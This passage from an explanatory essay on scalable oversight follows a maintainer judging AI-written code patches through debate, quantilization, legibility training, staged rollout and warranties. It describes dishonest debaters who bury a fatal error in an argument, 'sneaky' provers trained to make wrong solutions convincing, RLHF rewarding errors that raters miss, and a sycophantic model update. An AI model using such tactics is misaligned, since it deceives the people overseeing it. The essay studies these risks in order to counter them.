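The maintainer could also have two AI systems debate a patch, with her as the judge. Each system tries to convince her, and the argument narrows until she can settle the remaining point. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one system writes a large patch and the other reviews it.

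The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value for some input. The author defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer then disputes one step, where the function uses a library (a package of existing code), and the author quotes the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the program runs on a different version of the library. The judge only has to check which version is in use and doesn't need to understand the rest of the patch.

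Critique works if the reviewer can find the wrong step. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human judges and debaters in 2020. They found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which is known as the obfuscated-arguments problem.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a number is prime when it is actually the product of two very large primes. A computer can quickly tell that the number is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater divides all the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which, so it has to guess. If it picks a range without a factor, everything the dishonest debater says about that range is true, and the honest debater loses.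 A dishonest debater could win in the same way with a false argument that a patch is safe, if the argument had thousands of steps and one hidden error.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different set of rules. One system, the prover, divides its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true, so it doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a probability it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The argument continues on that subclaim, and the human judges the final step. If the prover named the right direction, its reward increases with the size of the estimator's error.

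Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover can do no better than pick a subclaim at random. That subclaim will probably be true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and the prover earns little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can limit a dishonest prover's average reward in this way with computing effort comparable to the prover's, as long as each step has only a few subclaims. The bound on the estimator's effort contains a factor of 2³ᵠ for q subclaims, which is over a billion when q is ten.

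An honest prover can be sure of a positive average reward only if it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of being wrong.

For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion, so ρ is 4. But if a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance that each is wrong could mean that exactly one of them is always wrong, which would make the conclusion certainly false. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels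 of subclaims. With two levels, this is 1/64 in the first case and 1/1,000 in the second. A small reward is hard to tell apart from what a dishonest prover might earn.

When the conditions fail, the rules lead the judge to reject good arguments rather than accept bad ones. These results are about idealised players and assume that the human judge is right about the final step. Three of the authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem.

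The stability condition is hard to meet for the maintainer because the claim "this patch never loses data" usually depends on every step being right. The agent could make its case more stable by adding a second protection, such as keeping the old copy of a file until the program has read the new one back. If losing data then required two wrong subclaims out of ten instead of one, ρ would fall from 10 to 5.

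## Deciding when some attributes stay hidden

When the checks are done, the maintainer still has to accept or reject a patch that may have the data-loss bug. Suppose that adopting a patch gains her project 100 and that the bug, if present, costs 1,500. If r is the residual flaw rate, the expected net value of adopting is:

100 − 1,500r

She breaks even on adopting when the residual flaw rate is 6.7%. The critic's help lowers her rate from 9.6% to 5.1%, which raises the value of adopting from about −45 to about +24.

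Zero means leaving the program as it is. If a colleague could write the fix by hand, she should compare the agent's patch with the colleague's. A handwritten patch that costs 50 in wages and has a 2% flaw rate is worth 100 − 50 − 30 = +20, only slightly less than the agent's +24.

### Uncertain rates and very large losses

She will rarely know the rate so precisely. After her test with 20 seeded defects, the rate could still be anywhere from about 6% to 13%, so the value of adopting could be anywhere from +10 to −95.

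For a single decision, only the average of her estimates matters. If she thinks 5.1% and 9.6% are equally likely, adopting the patch is worth about −10, so she should reject it. If she could find out the rate first, she would adopt only in the good case and gain 12 on average. Finding out is worth up to 12 for one patch, or up to 1,200 if the answer applies to 100 patches from the same generator.

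Very large losses can outweigh everything else in the calculation. Suppose the patch also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster with a loss of a million, such as damaging users' files along with their backups. This lowers the patch's value by 100, from +24 to −76. The value is positive only if the chance of disaster is below 24 in a million. By the rule of three, she would need about 125,000 random trials without a disaster to support that.

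If the disaster would end the project, even a positive average is a poor guide, because no later patches could make up the loss. A 1 in 10,000 chance per patch adds up to 9.5% over 1,000 patches. She might do better to set a limit on the total chance of such a disaster and refuse any patch that would push the total over it.

### Selecting less strongly

If the best-looking proposals are also the most likely to have a hidden flaw, one remedy is to select less strongly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) describes quantilization, a method by institute researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a competent person might take. It ranks them by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

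Suppose the maintainer has 40 patches from a trusted source and picks one at random from the four that look best. Those four cannot contain more hidden harm in total than all 40 do, so the patch she picks has, on average, at most a quarter of the hidden harm in all 40, which is ten times the average per patch.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the general step. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Actions in the top fraction become 1/q times as likely and the rest become impossible, with any action on the boundary in between. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. If c(a) is a hidden cost that is never negative, multiplying by c(a) and adding up gives:

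Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

Picking from the top 10% therefore raises the expected cost at most tenfold, and picking from the top 1% at most a hundredfold. (Taking the best of k patches has a similar limit of k times.)

No other method with the same guarantee has a higher expected score than the quantilizer. If a method makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as before, the guarantee fails because all the hidden harm might come from that action. Among methods that stay within that limit, the quantilizer scores highest because it gives the top-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows.

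The guarantee is useful only if hidden flaws in the trusted distribution do a tolerable amount of harm. Suppose 0.5% of patches by the project's own programmers lose data. Picking from their top 10% gives a flaw rate of at most 5%, so adopting the chosen patch is worth at least +25. Picking from their top 1% could give a rate of 50%. Among the agent's patches, 13% have the bug, so every patch in the top 10% could have it and there is no guarantee.

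Picking at random from the best four of 40 patches gives lower visible quality, on average, than picking the best one. If quality follows a bell curve, the best patch is about 2.2 standard deviations above average, and the random pick is about 1.7 above.

The bound also fails if hidden attributes can be good as well as bad. Suppose half of the trusted patches do hidden harm of 100 and the other half do hidden good of 100. The average harm is zero, so the bound of ten times the average is also zero, but the top 10% could consist entirely of harmful patches. Carey shows that when a score can be wrong by any amount in either direction, only plain imitation of the trusted distribution has a guarantee.

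Weak selection can also be worse than none. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a toy example in which a score greatly overrates an output that is already common. The average true reward starts at about 0.31 and falls as selection gets stronger. When the score instead overrates rare outputs, one form of optimisation first raises the true reward to about 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40 when pushed further.

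Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games with flawed scores. In one, the score rewarded a simulated robot for leaning forward when its designer wanted it to walk, and a system that fully optimised the score fell over. Quantilizers beat full optimisation in all three games, but in two they did somewhat worse than copying all the human demonstrations.

MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent picks each of three steps from the top 10%, a harmful combination of steps can become 1,000 times as likely as it would be without that selection. Training a model to quantilize is also still an open problem, according to a comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation. The maintainer can avoid that problem by sampling 40 patches and choosing one of the top four at random, but she has to pay for the 39 she doesn't use.

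### Asking for proposals that are easier to check

She can also refuse patches that are hard to check. She can ask the agent to make small changes, use separate modules, give a reason for each step, and save files with a widely used library instead of its own code. A library that has handled billions of saves has a track record that new code lacks. But if the library has a flaw, every project that uses it may fail at the same time.

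Developers can also train models to be easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, studied legibility, or whether a reader can follow a solution well enough to spot its errors. They first trained a GPT-4-family model on grade-school mathematics problems for correct answers alone. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

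Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it was told to be "helpful" and with wrong ones when it was told to be "sneaky". After each round, they trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions. Over the rounds, people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately, until these were as legible as the model's solutions had been before any of this training.

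The verifier had to be weaker than the prover, but not too weak. Verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power worked. One with a ten-thousandth made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard to follow. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, people's judgements did not improve significantly.

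Training for legibility lowered accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts it at about 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only on correctness. If the same figures held for patches, the less accurate agent could still be the better choice. Suppose the maintainer adopts every usable patch. An agent that produces one for 80% of requests, with a residual flaw rate of 9.6%, is worth 0.8 × −45 = −36 per request, while an agent that produces one for 60%, with a flaw rate of 5.1%, is worth +14. If the flaw rate were already 5.1% without legibility training, the training would have to bring it below about 4.5% to justify the same loss of accuracy.

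Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss by using two models. A solver finds the answer, and a translator rewrites the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. If the solver is wrong, training penalises the translator for being convincing. Accuracy was 56.9% with the translator, 57.0% without it, and 22.3% with their version of the older method. They used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

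More accurate models can produce less legible reasoning, but they don't always. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two weak models partial reasoning from 12 open models and measured how often the weak models could finish the problem. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to be less helpful (a correlation of −0.39). The most accurate model ranked eleventh for helpfulness, but the model that ranked first was among the three most accurate. Because the readers were also AI models, the experiment is only indirect evidence about people.

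All these training methods need problems with known answers. It is not yet known whether legibility learned on such problems carries over to patches whose hidden flaws nobody can label, and the maintainer's case depends on this.

### Changing what the generator is trained for

If developers can measure an attribute, such as whether a patch survives simultaneous saves, they can add it to the training objective. This lowers the flaw rate among the proposals, so it helps even selectors who never learn that the bug exists.

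Adding an attribute to the objective has two drawbacks. Once the agent trains on a test, the developers need another test that is held out from training. The attributes still missing from the objective may also get worse. If speed and data protection both earn reward, for example, the agent may spend less time on compatibility with other programs. Neth likewise argues that several proxies used together can still leave out whatever nobody can measure.

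The maintainer usually cannot retrain the agent herself, but she can name the attribute in her request and send traced failures to the supplier. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, naming the attribute improved security, but less of the code worked.

### Adopting in stages

She can also limit the damage a flaw does before she finds it. For this she needs to be able to return to the old version of the program, which must therefore be able to open files saved by the new one. She also needs to list, before release, the late consequences to look for. OpenAI was able to withdraw its sycophantic update within days, but its earlier trial with a small share of users had not measured sycophancy.

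A schedule for the patch might look like this:

| When | Who has the patch | What she watches | When she goes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Nobody | Whether the old version opens the new files | If any file fails to open |
| Week 1 | 1% of users, all with backups | Saved files that differ from what the user had open | After one confirmed loss |
| Weeks 2–5 | 10% of users | The same, and complaints from people whose programs read the files | After one confirmed loss or a broken program |
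| From week 6 | Everyone | The daily number of damaged files | If losses exceed those of the old version |
| Months 6, 12 and 24 | Everyone | Hours spent on this code, compared with similar code | If costs pass a limit set beforehand, she has it rewritten |

The program should compare saved files automatically, because users may not notice a loss for months. If all her users make a million risky pairs of saves a day, the first week covers 70,000 pairs. If none of those pairs causes a loss, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 1 in 23,000. The next four weeks cover 2.8 million pairs and, if there are still no losses, lower the bound to about 1 in 900,000, which would still allow roughly one loss a day after full release.

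Suppose her residual flaw rate is 9.6%, the early stages reveal 80% of flaws, and a flaw caught early does only 5% of the damage. The average damage per flaw falls from 1,500 to 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 1,500 = 360, so flaws reduce the value of adopting by 35 instead of 145. If monitoring and delay reduce it by 20, and withdrawing flawed patches loses another 7 of the gain, adopting is worth +38 instead of −45.

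With these figures, the early stages must reveal about half of the flaws before adopting the patch in stages is better than rejecting it. They won't reveal that share of bugs that appear only once a year. Removing the patch also gets harder as other code comes to depend on it, and by month 24 removal may do more harm than the flaw.

### Warranties and liability

The supplier could bear some of the loss, through a warranty or legal liability. Suppose it pays the maintainer 1,500 for each flawed patch that she can prove lost data, and she can prove this for half of them. At a flaw rate of 9.6%, she gets back an average of 72 per patch, so adopting is worth +28 before she pays for the warranty.

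The price of the warranty may also indicate what the supplier believes about its flaw rate. A supplier with a 9.6% flaw rate expects to pay out 72 per patch, and one with a 2% rate expects to pay out 15. If a supplier offers the warranty for 20, it probably believes its rate is low, unless it expects few customers to prove a claim.

A warranty gives the supplier no reason to fix a flaw that nobody observes. For example, a guarantee that the car will run doesn't stop a mechanic from selling unnecessary repairs. A warranty can also make matters worse, because a supplier that pays only for proven flaws benefits from flaws that are hard to prove. RLHF can similarly reward errors that raters miss.

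For such credence attributes, someone other than the buyer must be able to observe the flaw. The person harmed may be able to, as when the patch breaks another company's program. A supplier's records across thousands of customers may show a pattern that no single customer could see. Or the contract may allow a specialist to examine a random sample of patches. If the specialist examines one in 50 and finds every flaw in it, a penalty of 50 × 1,500 = 75,000 per flaw found gives the supplier the same incentive as paying 1,500 for every flaw. An audit doesn't help if even the specialist can't judge the attribute.

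The warranty must also last long enough, and the supplier must be able to pay. Mortgage buyers who could return a loan only if it defaulted within three months had little protection against later defaults. If one bug causes losses in 10,000 projects on the same day, claims of 1,500 each come to 15 million, which could bankrupt a small supplier when its customers need the money.

### Signs that selection is failing

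Rising approval is a warning sign if later defects do not fall. Suppose the maintainer approved 60% of patches last year and 80% this year, but in both years 6% of accepted patches caused a traced failure within 90 days. Whatever made the patches more acceptable to her did not make them safer. She should compare patches of the same age, because recent ones have had less time to fail.

There may be an innocent explanation, such as harder tasks. Neth warns that the effects of optimising a proxy may be delayed and that unrelated events can also make things worse, so it is hard to tell why an outcome changed. To test whether her choices help, she could pick at random from the patches that pass her checks for one request in ten, then compare their later defects with those of the patches she chose herself. If hers do no better over a few hundred requests, her preferences probably do little to reduce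 the flaws that matter.

Another sign of hidden attributes is that unexpected failures cluster in the kinds of proposals that no one checks. Suppose changes to file formats make up 10% of accepted patches but cause 14 of the last 20 unexpected failures. Some clustering is normal even in a good process, since checks remove the flaws they cover and leave the others. But the cluster shows where to add a check, and failures that continue after that are a reason to worry.

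A lack of surprises is reassuring only if somebody would have noticed them. If the program doesn't compare saved files and nobody records the hours spent on maintenance, the maintainer will see few failures even if there are many. Critics that all miss the same kind of problem may also report nothing.
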